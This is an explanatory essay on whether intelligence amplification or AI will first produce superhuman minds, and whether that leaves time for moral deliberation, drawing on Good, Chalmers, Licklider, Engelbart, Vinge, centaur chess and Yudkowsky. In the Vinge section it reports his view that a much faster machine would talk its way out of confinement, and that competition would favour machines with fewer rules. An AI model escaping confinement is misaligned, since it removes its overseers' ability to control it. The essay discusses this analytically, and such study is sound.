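# Intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence: which comes first, and whether their spread leaves time for moral judgement

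## What the question is, and the terms it uses

Intelligence amplification (IA) is any method that makes people better at solving problems that are hard because of the thinking they require. Examples include writing, search engines and, to the extent that they work, drugs, brain implants and the genetic selection of embryos. Since the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge published *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), people who write about the long-term future have argued over whether IA or artificial intelligence (AI) will first produce minds well beyond today's best, and which order would be safer.

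Moral judgement enters the argument because such minds could make choices that nobody could later reverse, and humanity has no agreed way of making those choices. One optimistic view is that if weaker AI and IA spread widely before AI jumps far past human ability, people gain both the time and the tools to work out how to make moral decisions. That view depends on four conditions:

1. Weaker AI and IA spread widely before the takeoff, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it.
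2. The interval is long enough for people to reach moral conclusions and act on them.
3. The tools improve people's moral judgement, and not only their power to get what they already want.
4. The conclusions bind those who build and direct the most powerful systems.

The claim is true only if all four conditions hold, so someone with moderate confidence in each should have rather little confidence in the claim. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the claim about a 24% chance.

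Different authors have argued for different parts of it. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, the technologist J. Storrs Hall expected a full decade to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people. Hall also thought that humans have become more moral mostly because they have become smarter, and that AIs would become more moral in the same way. Hall's evidence is that crime is associated with low IQ, and that societies have grown more peaceful while human genes have barely changed. Neither fact separates the effect of intelligence from other causes. Career criminals are also mostly poor, as Hall notes, and peaceful societies have police and courts as well as better ideas. Hall expected no single group to control that decade, which reduces the worry about tyranny but leaves it unclear who could make condition 4 true.

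Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wanted the early stages of AI self-improvement to go slowly, with people closely involved, while the theory of AI ethics advanced alongside the software. They also wanted powerful AI soon, before the world had built so much computing infrastructure that less scrupulous developers could rush ahead by brute force. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, went further and proposed an AI that must raise human intelligence to match its own before each new round of self-improvement. This would build condition 1 into the AI's design. But Cortese concedes that software is much easier to modify than a brain. An AI built this way would therefore spend most of its time waiting, and a rival's AI without this requirement would overtake it.

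The closest modern version is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they want people to build AI tools for checking arguments, forecasting and advising decision-makers before that happens. They are not optimistic about condition 2, though, and write that by default there will be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

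### Ways of amplifying intelligence, and how to measure the gain

Methods of IA fall into three families. External tools move part of the work of thinking outside the head. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (TsviBT, 2024) lists the printing press, the text editor and the search engine, along with habits of thought such as mathematical proof. Changes to the living brain include drugs, gene editing in adult brain cells, transplanted neurons, and electrodes that link one brain area to another. Changes before birth, often called reprogenetics, act on the genes a child starts life with.

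Some families take effect much faster than others. A new program can reach its users the day it comes out, while a child with chosen genes needs about two decades to become a working scientist. External tools also overlap with AI, because a person who thinks a problem through with a chatbot is both using weak AI and receiving IA.

Gains in intelligence are usually expressed in IQ points. Test designers fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15. About 1 person in 740 scores above 145, three standard deviations above average, and about 1 in 32,000 scores above 160. Above 190, six standard deviations up, the share is about 1 in a billion, or about eight people alive today. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level, so the last figure is mainly an extrapolation from the curve.

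Strong amplification means a gain of roughly 30 points or more for one person, and weak amplification means anything smaller. Authors use different cut-offs. In *FAQ: Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification?*, TsviBT puts "weak" below 15 points and "strong" above 37.5, with a medium band between them.

Weak amplification can still matter if enough people use it. TsviBT works through a case in which a random tenth of the population adopts a method that raises IQ by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points. Users who would have scored 152.5 now score 160, so scores of 160 and above become about 7.3 times as common among users and about 1.6 times as common across the whole population (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.3). TsviBT thinks no current method realistically delivers that gain on average, so the case is hypothetical for now.

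IQ leaves out much of what the optimistic view depends on. TsviBT wants more wisdom, taste, creativity and judgement in the world, and treats IQ as a very imperfect but measurable stand-in for them. People can also train for IQ tests or cheat on them. The tests don't measure what a person wants, which is why some philosophers treat moral enhancement, the deliberate improvement of people's moral motives or judgement, as a separate project from making them cleverer.

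### AGI, superintelligence, takeoff and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. AI Impacts' *Human-level AI* uses a similar term, "human-level AI", for AI that can reproduce approximately everything a human can do. Weaker AI is any AI that falls short of AGI.

Superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The definition doesn't specify what the mind is made of, so it could be a sufficiently amplified person or an improved whole brain emulation (a detailed model of one human brain running on a computer). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines a superintelligence as at least as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse.

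A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years to decades. Fast takeoffs also tend to be concentrated in fewer projects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik contrasts a "soft" takeoff, in which many sectors of society adapt together to incremental advances, with a "hard" one, in which a single project gets far ahead of everyone else.

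A takeoff spread over most of a decade would count as "slow" here, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think change at about that pace would still be too fast for human institutions to keep up with. Technology would speed up about tenfold, while human brains, terms of office and treaty negotiations would keep roughly their old pace. They compare this to the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

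Alignment means making an AI's aims match what its makers or humanity intend. Older texts use the term "Friendly AI". The idea is about as old as the worry that AI could destroy humanity. In a 1959 report that Stafforini excerpts, the British statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring utopia or exterminate humanity. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people.

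The "or" in that definition of alignment matters a lot for condition 4, because an AI that faithfully serves its makers is aligned in one sense even if they care nothing for what everyone else has concluded about morality. Good (1962) thought it desirable to have, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. The proposal shows that the question of who should control such machines goes back at least to 1962.

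### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The reason to expect a takeoff comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design better machines than any human can. Since humans designed it, it can also design something better than itself. Its successors can do the same, and human intelligence falls far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Chalmers leaves this condition out of his quotation, but Vinge's paper includes it.

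Chalmers turned this into a numbered argument to find its weakest point. Its three steps are that there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than the smartest human, and soon after that superintelligence. All three hold only if nothing stops intelligent beings from using their abilities, as war or a ban on the research could.

Good's argument depends mostly on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations multiply intelligence nearly 14,000 times. But if returns diminish, as in Chalmers's counterexample, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's argument doesn't establish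 which of these cases is the real one.

It also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. Chalmers addresses that with a separate argument about speed, which Eliezer Yudkowsky put briefly in 1996. If computers double in speed for every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months. Continued indefinitely, the intervals would add up to four years, but physical limits would cut the series short. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Chalmers allows decades for each of the last two steps, but notes that some people expect the final one to take days. Condition 2 is entirely about the difference between these estimates.

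None of Good's steps requires a machine. Chalmers restates the argument without using the word "intelligence", relying only on some ability that grows along with the power to create minds that have more of it. Amplified neuroscientists who find better ways to amplify neuroscientists would fit. Chalmers accepts this, but suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's architecture may impose limits. The length of a human generation would also slow any explosion that relied on changes made before birth.

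The restated version also shows why condition 3 may be hard to meet. In an explosion, other abilities rise only to the extent that they depend on the self-amplifying one. Chalmers suggests that the ability to calculate may correlate well with measured intelligence, and wisdom less well. If moral judgement depends only loosely on skill at designing minds, an explosion could multiply the power to act while barely improving the judgement that guides it.

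### Three meanings of "moral framework"

A moral framework is an agreed way of settling moral questions, but people who hope for one have had three different things in mind.

Some mean a procedure for deliberating and deciding, such as a treaty process or a constitutional convention. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start designing institutions now for the rights of digital beings and for property in space. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. Condition 2 is the one such a procedure is most likely to fail.

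Others mean a specification of values that developers write down and train into an AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the orders of the President. They argue that developers need to decide in advance what it should do when an order might breach the Constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. A specification could be ready much sooner than a treaty, but the developers may get it wrong. Goertzel and Pitt thought there were strong reasons to believe that human values are too complex for any compact set of formal rules.

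A third group hopes for better decision-makers. TsviBT wants to create many people able to solve the philosophical problems that AGI raises, and does not try to predict what they will conclude. Hall similarly hopes that AIs which have absorbed all of moral philosophy, and understand it better than we do, might end up teaching us. This approach depends most on condition 3, and it also needs other people to listen. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that government officials could already take advice from impartial experts, yet choose their advisers in significant part for acquaintance, loyalty and ideology.

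### Forecast and recommendation

"AI-first" and "IA-first" can each describe a forecast or a recommendation about whether AI or amplified people will, or should, be first to far exceed today's best minds. Good was AI-first in both senses, since he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and held that human survival depended on building one early. TsviBT recommends IA-first, and thinks there is probably still time for children with chosen genes to grow up. In a later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), TsviBT asks whether amplifying human intelligence raises or lowers the risk that AGI destroys humanity, and expects it to lower the risk. TsviBT published the reasoning partly to invite counterarguments, and accepts that they could be a reason to stop the work.

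The forecast and the recommendation are separate senses of "comes first", but the forecast affects what the recommendation requires. If AGI is five years away and a generation of amplified adults is twenty-five years away, then anyone who recommends IA-first is also recommending that somebody hold AI back for two decades, and needs to explain how. Goertzel and Pitt doubted that any government could do it, because countries that banned the research would lose ground to those that continued, and a secret AI project is much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A forecast that amplified people will come first wouldn't settle the recommendation either, because people clever enough to make AI safe may also be clever enough to build it sooner.

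## 1956 to 1993: computers that extend human thinking

Plans for amplifying intelligence with machines are almost as old as the electronic computer. In one of the first, *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) pointed out that few people score over 150 on IQ tests and nobody scores over 200, so there was little point in waiting for a genius to solve the problems that defeat everyone else. He compared this to the Romans hoping to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering. Physical power grew when people learned to control energy from outside their own bodies. A workman who controls a thousand horsepower supplies about a tenth of one horsepower himself, and Ashby wrote that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million. The figure shows how ambitious the idea was, but it isn't a meaningful test score, because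 IQ records a person's rank in a population.

### Ashby: problem-solving as selection

Ashby thought that producing possible answers is easy, and that intelligence lies in choosing among them. His example was the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. It has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of about 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to specify it. If a molecule's left and right turns after each collision are read as binary digits, then by Ashby's calculation the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the right 73 digits more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they produce false equations just as readily, and air has no way to select the true ones.

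The natural unit of selection is the bit. Choosing between two equally likely options takes one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of options, so choosing one out of N takes log₂N bits. Suppose you need a plumber and know only two, Brown and Green. Deciding on Green is a one-bit selection. Your secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so your one bit has determined a selection of log₂50,000, or about 15.6, bits. The difference comes from the secretary and the directory, much as most of the energy in a factory comes from the coal rather than from the man who shovels it.

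Ashby wanted to apply this to social problems. The designer would state conditions, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. A machine coupled to the economy would then keep making changes until all the conditions held. A small device called the Homeostat already worked this way, trying random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles came to rest in the middle of their dials.

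A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many for any conceivable machine to test. But if the machine can settle each component separately, it needs only 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 tests, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby believed that social and economic problems often break up in this way, at least partly and for a time, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly.

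In today's terms, Ashby's amplifier is closer to AI than to IA. Once the designer has stated the goal, the machine works alone, and nobody's own thinking improves. The designer makes all the moral judgements when choosing the conditions, before the search begins, and the machine looks for whatever meets them. A police state could satisfy all three of Ashby's conditions. Such an amplifier therefore does not help meet condition 3, that the tools improve people's judgement as well as their power to get what they already want.

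### Licklider and Engelbart: keeping the person in the loop

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to think together while a problem was still taking shape. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes an informal study he made of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 to find out where a computer could help. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures into a comparable form, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds.

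If a computer had done all of that 85% instantly, Licklider could have done the same work in 15% of the time, or about 6.7 times as fast. That is the upper limit for the tasks he attempted. But he also noticed that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable, so a computer might also have changed what he worked on. The evidence is his record of his own work, which he acknowledged was an inadequate sample.

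Licklider expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years", while computers did the routine work. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. An Air Force study group had estimated that AI would not do much militarily significant thinking on its own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he wrote that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

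This is the earliest form of the argument that the time in between is what matters. Licklider assumed that useful tools would spread before machines took over (condition 1) and hoped that the interval would be long (condition 2), but he had no way to estimate its length. He expected it to be the most creative period in human history, but he had scientific, technical and military uses in mind and didn't suggest using the time to settle moral questions. One of his reasons for wanting faster interaction was to help a military commander who might have only ten minutes for a critical decision, a limit that computers wouldn't extend.

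Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) that the thing to improve is the whole system of a person, the language they think in, their tools, their methods and their training. For example, a person can do little long division unaided, but can do a great deal with training, paper, Arabic numerals and a procedure. On this view, a new computer may add little until people also change how they work with it, and a better way of running a discussion counts as amplification as much as a better machine does.

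Of the early frameworks, Engelbart's has the most room for a moral framework in the sense of a procedure, since a method of deliberation is one of the parts that people can redesign. But Engelbart (1963), *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defines augmenting someone as making them more able to approach a complex situation, understand it well enough for their particular needs, and solve it. This measure of success doesn't separate better judgement from greater power, since a swindler with better tools would also meet it.

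### Vinge's "much easier road"

Licklider and Engelbart wanted computers to make people more capable. Thirty years later, Vinge argued that the same line of work could lead to superhuman intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to it. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same. Interfaces might become so intimate that one could reasonably regard the user as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. All but the first are forms of intelligence amplification (IA), though Vinge used the term mainly for networks and interfaces.

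Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a colleague had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. As of December 2026, four years of that period remain. The forecast rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that it could be wrong. If single neurons do far more computing than most experts assumed, the machines of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and superhuman intelligence might never arrive.

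Vinge thought it very likely that IA was "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. In his view, evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans, so building on what we have should be easier than working out what we are and then constructing a machine to match. He added that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted IA taken seriously but did not want AI research to lose attention or money, because he expected each field to help the other.

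His argument rests on the weak premise that people who build an AI must first understand the human mind. Four years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million moves a second, and nobody had needed to work out how he thought. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled that AI researchers were dismayed that it played like a machine, without the human creativity and intuition their predecessors had dreamed of.

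An ordinary computer science department could have taken on most of the projects Vinge proposed. He wanted software that combined human intuition with machine search on optimisation problems, art made by people and computers together, portable access to networks, and decision-support programs that took guidance from their users as well as giving them answers. He also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was progressing faster than anything else on the list. He imagined direct links to the brain as a more distant project. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and he suggested experiments on animal embryos to see whether a developing brain could grow around an electronic connection.

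Another project was software to help groups think together, for example by separating each member's expertise from their ego. Vinge limited it to working teams and warned that in politics it would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. His warning is a problem for the hope that shared tools will produce a shared moral framework, because condition 4 is about binding the people who make the rules.

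Vinge had hoped that IA would be safer than AI, but near the end of the paper he admitted that he couldn't show it. One reviewer had told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". But a machine can lack human aggression and still not care about humans at all, and the same paper lists human extinction among the possible results. Vinge also saw no good way to restrain machines. He thought that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that competition would favour machines with fewer built-in rules.

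He did not expect the IA route to be slow either. Whichever route came first, he thought the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would be like a month or two, "or a day or two", afterwards. On that timescale, condition 2 fails for amplified people just as it does for AI.

He did think IA might help with ethics. He argued that our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds joined by slow links such as speech, and that they may not fit minds that can merge or copy parts of themselves. He expected research into IA and fast communication between minds to improve our understanding of what would replace these ideas. He offered, as a first hint, a rule he remembered from I. J. Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. He conceded that most of his friends didn't believe in the rule,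 because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains by following it.

### Testing a proposal: human-computer chess teams

Chess gave Vinge's list its clearest test. He had noted that programs could already beat almost everyone, and asked what a person could do with that power "to get something even better". In 1998 Kasparov tried this in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with both players free to consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3:3. ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* credits Topalov's efficient use of the program Fritz in defence, which suggests that the computer had narrowed the gap between them.

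A 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), their opponents included grandmasters who had powerful computers and were rated about 1,000 points higher. Under chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in 300 games.

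The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them and compared what different programs made of each line. They had prepared their openings thoroughly and knew how each program tended to misjudge certain positions. In one game of the final, almost every program ranked the same move first, but they chose another that fitted their plan better and won. Kasparov concluded, much as Engelbart would have predicted, that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and even strong players with a machine and a worse process.

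On how much the people added, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. P(H) is the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the machine alone and P(H+A) that of the team.

- Augmentation is P(H+A) − P(H), the amount by which the machine improves the person.
- Synergy is P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}, the amount by which the team beats its better member.

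If a person scores 20% alone, an engine 80% alone and the two together 75%, augmentation is 55 points, the team's gain over the person alone. Synergy is minus 5 points because the team does worse than the engine alone.

In the freestyle years, humans and computers together do seem to have played somewhat better than either alone. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) counts eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and reports that human-computer teams consistently took first place. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study by Kenneth Regan, gives more mixed evidence. It compares the teams' moves with those of unaided computers from the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 as the judge. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the judge's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers',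 mainly because of one set of computer matches, which had longer time limits. So the human contribution was probably real, but not large.

The advantage of human-computer teams over computers alone also shrank. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in a freestyle chess qualifier (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). About a week later, a human-led team won the final and the machine came sixth (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

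Human input lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, describes the decline of human input in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). As recently as 2017, he beat the Russian champion with a new opening move that a human had thought of and a computer had confirmed. After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

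A run of draws doesn't prove that the human adds nothing, because very good play on both sides may leave no room for an advantage to show. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter SimonM proposes a better test, in which Edwards and his set-up would play a standard engine operated by a novice. Another commenter, RomanS, thinks the winning strategy is to remove the human and spend the money on computing power. Most of the evidence now supports RomanS's view, but SimonM's test would be more convincing than the tournament tables.

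Shoresh and Loewenstein ran a simulation that helps explain the decline. They paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a manager program chose between them. In a test with partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% against a common opponent and Leela alone scored 35%. The team scored about 50% with a strong chess engine as manager, and 54% with a manager trained only to pick which partner to follow. It scored 80% with a manager that could simulate both partners and the opponent.

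They then replaced Leela with stronger versions. After the first upgrade, both ordinary managers still beat Leela alone, though by less. After further upgrades, neither did. The oracle still found plenty of useful moves from Maia, but nobody without its unfair knowledge could tell which ones they were. In that situation, a human who overrules the engine will usually make things worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe this as an asymmetry, because as the machine becomes stronger relative to a person, the person has fewer chances to improve its choice but just as many to make it worse.

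Chess therefore gives a rough length for Licklider's interim in one field. An unaided machine first topped a freestyle qualifier ten years after Deep Blue's victory, and engines took roughly another fifteen years to remove most of the human contribution from correspondence play. Other fields could take more or less time, depending on how fast the machines improve after matching people. Edwards expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to feel similar pressure within a decade. His inference is plausible where results are easy to check, and later trials of people working with AI are more direct evidence about it than chess is.

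The comparison with chess fails for moral questions, because chess players agree on what counts as winning. Licklider's partnership left the choice of goals to people, a task that chess does not test. Calculating synergy also requires scoring the person, the machine and the team by the same standard. People who disagree about morality would score the same answers differently, so they could not agree that a machine had surpassed them or that working with one had improved their judgement.

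Chess players have also used what they learned from machines when playing without them. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at fifteen. Kasparov noted that this record stood until 1991 and that players then broke it twenty times by 2010, helped by strong programs and huge databases of games. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that human games did not contain, and taught them to four elite grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better at the positions the researchers set them. This is amplification in the full sense because the improvement stays with the person, although the grandmasters remained far behind the machine.

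## 1996 to 2013: the case that AI would arrive first

Vinge thought amplification was the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, but many of the people who took his subject most seriously came to disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, at first agreed with Vinge. In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) hoped for a "coming Age of Neurohackers" who would make people cleverer by operating on their brains. By 2008 he had considered both fields and chosen AI, mainly because he didn't expect any technique that took people beyond the human range to arrive soon enough to affect the development of self-improving AI. He explained his choice in a book chapter on AI and global risk, part of which reappeared online as *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009).

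### Why an evolved brain is hard to upgrade

Algernon's Law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, holds that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." If a simple mutation made people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread long ago. Any other simple way to make people much cleverer is therefore likely to have a hidden drawback.

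In 1996 Yudkowsky proposed creating "Specialists", people with one greatly enlarged ability and several weakened ones, and thought the trade-off might be worth it. He guessed that particular emotions activate particular abilities. Frustration, for example, would prompt people to design things by trying new combinations of parts. A surgeon would find where the chosen emotion arises in the brain and stimulate that spot continuously, starting in childhood, and the brain would gradually devote more neurons to the matching ability and fewer to others. The procedure would first be tested on chimpanzees for a year. Yudkowsky called the links between emotions and abilities tentative and admitted that nobody could predict the side effects.

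By 2009 he was more pessimistic. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now. If a surgeon enlarged the frontal cortex, every region connected to it would receive signals outside the range it evolved to handle. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, may be a natural example. People with it are often very sociable and lack the ordinary fear of strangers, and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon traced some of this to a frontal cortex that is too large relative to the rest of the brain. Others suspect that people with the syndrome talk well because they practise the skills they have, but practice doesn't explain why they lack a fear of strangers.

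The argument also bears on condition 3, that the tools improve moral judgement. Yudkowsky warned that an enhanced person's goals might shift gradually, without their noticing, as their emotional balance changed. One reader replied that people's goals shift all the time without surgery, and that they are usually glad of it afterwards. But being glad afterwards is weak evidence that the shift was good, because the person judging it has already changed, and someone who had lost all capacity for empathy wouldn't miss it.

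The fragility argument has two large gaps. The first is that some of the limits on human brains have eased. Evolution favoured people who left many surviving children when food was scarce and a baby's head had to fit through its mother's pelvis. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain that needed more energy might have been a disadvantage then but useful now. Caesarean sections have made head size less of a constraint. The second gap is that people already differ widely in intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 145 has a brain that works normally, so a method that combined genetic variants already common in the population could raise intelligence a long way without leaving the range that evolution has tested.

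Yudkowsky accepted that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is a different task from taking a Nobel laureate beyond the human range. He thought only the second would help much against threats to human survival, since for anything less you could recruit an existing genius. But by the bell curve, only about 250,000 people alive score above 160, and few of them work on any given problem, so a method that multiplied their number by ten would matter a great deal. Fragility is a good reason to doubt that surgeons will produce superhuman minds safely, but it gives little reason to dismiss strong amplification within the human range, and nobody has yet tried either.

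### Speed, copying and access to the code

A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a two-gigahertz processor completes two billion cycles, or ten million times as many. Signals travel along fast nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second and along wires at more than half the speed of light, which is at least 1.5 million times faster.

Yudkowsky also argued from physics that hardware could speed up thought far more than any improvement to living neurons could. A neuron gives off about a million times as much heat per operation as the theoretical minimum for an irreversible one-bit operation at room temperature. Hardware near that minimum could therefore run the brain's computations a million times faster on the same power. At that speed, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds.

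These figures describe what physics allows, and real AI systems are much slower. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a language model. A chip working efficiently needs about 100 microseconds for one large matrix multiplication, the basic operation of these models. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of them, one after another, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). That comes to 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. At three-quarters of a word per token, the model writes about 2,250 words a minute. This is roughly nine times as fast as an ordinary person reads, which is far less than a million times as fast. Engineers can trade efficiency for speed, and other chips have other limits.

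Running a mind faster doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent. Vinge had asked in *The coming technological singularity* whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Speed can produce a takeoff only if somebody first writes software that is intelligent enough to be worth speeding up.

Copying has mattered more than raw speed. Even a genius takes years to learn a field, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and nobody can duplicate the result. Once developers have trained an AI, they can run as many copies as their hardware allows. A thousand copies of the 50-token model would write more than three billion words a day. They would all have the same blind spots, though, so the thousandth copy would add less than the second. Copying also helps with condition 1, since implants can spread only one operation at a time.

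The third advantage of software is access to its own code. People learn and practise, and their discoveries help them make more discoveries, but nobody has rewritten the human brain, which is much the same as it was ten thousand years ago. An AI could in principle rewrite its own code, including the part that does the rewriting.

Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by piling up layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction would die out unless each fission caused, on average, at least one more. Fermi calculated correctly that the pile would reach that threshold at the 57th layer. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, a single improvement leads to about 1,670 in total and the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process can go on indefinitely. A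 tiny change in the AI could therefore change the outcome enormously, and steady progress beforehand would give little warning. The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that AI research has such a threshold or that the average stays above one as the easy improvements run out.

The access argument assumed an AI made of code that a programmer, or the AI itself, could read. Today's leading systems store most of their knowledge in billions of learned numbers, which neither people nor the systems can read like a program. AI does help to write the software that trains its successors, so part of the self-improvement loop exists, but it works by training new models, not by an AI editing itself. The advantage that has clearly survived is the freedom to experiment. Engineers can copy a model, alter it, test it and go back to the original if the change does harm, whereas a neurosurgeon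 cannot restore a patient's brain from a copy.

### Methods that can be improved again and again

Chalmers gave an argument that doesn't depend on fast hardware. He calls a method of making minds extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent minds. Biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, isn't obviously extendible. As Chalmers more or less puts it, having better sex doesn't mean our babies will be geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limit, because past a certain point a more accurate emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same person.

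Other methods look extendible. Programmers can nearly always improve a program they have written. If a learning algorithm produces human-level AI, researchers can refine the algorithm or train for longer, and if artificial evolution produces it, they can run the evolution further. Chalmers concludes that AI would surpass the human level soon after reaching it. If the first human-level AI came from a method that isn't extendible, such as emulation, he expects that AI to help researchers find one that is.

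Events have supported this argument better than any other in the debate. Developers have made language models steadily more capable by using much the same method with more computing power and data and better algorithms. Chalmers had doubted that direct programming would produce AI, but thought that learning or evolution should be able to if AI was possible at all.

But extendibility matters mainly for what happens after human-level AI, and much less for whether AI or amplified people come first. Reproduction already produces human-level minds, so amplification starts from there, while AI had to be built up to that level from scratch. In 2010 Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. Many forecasters now expect it well before 2040.

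Chalmers also accepts that genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible. But a generation takes about two decades, so five rounds of improvement would take about a century.

### Cost and law

Michael Anissimov, a futurist who helped to organise the Singularity Summit conferences, guessed in an interview with Gizmodo (2016) that AI would come first because developing it is "so much cheaper and cleaner." AI researchers work on paper and in code. Anissimov thought drugs were too poorly targeted to produce large gains, so serious amplification would need deep brain surgery and experimental implants, which can cause seizures, insanity or death. He also said most of the useful research into amplification was illegal.

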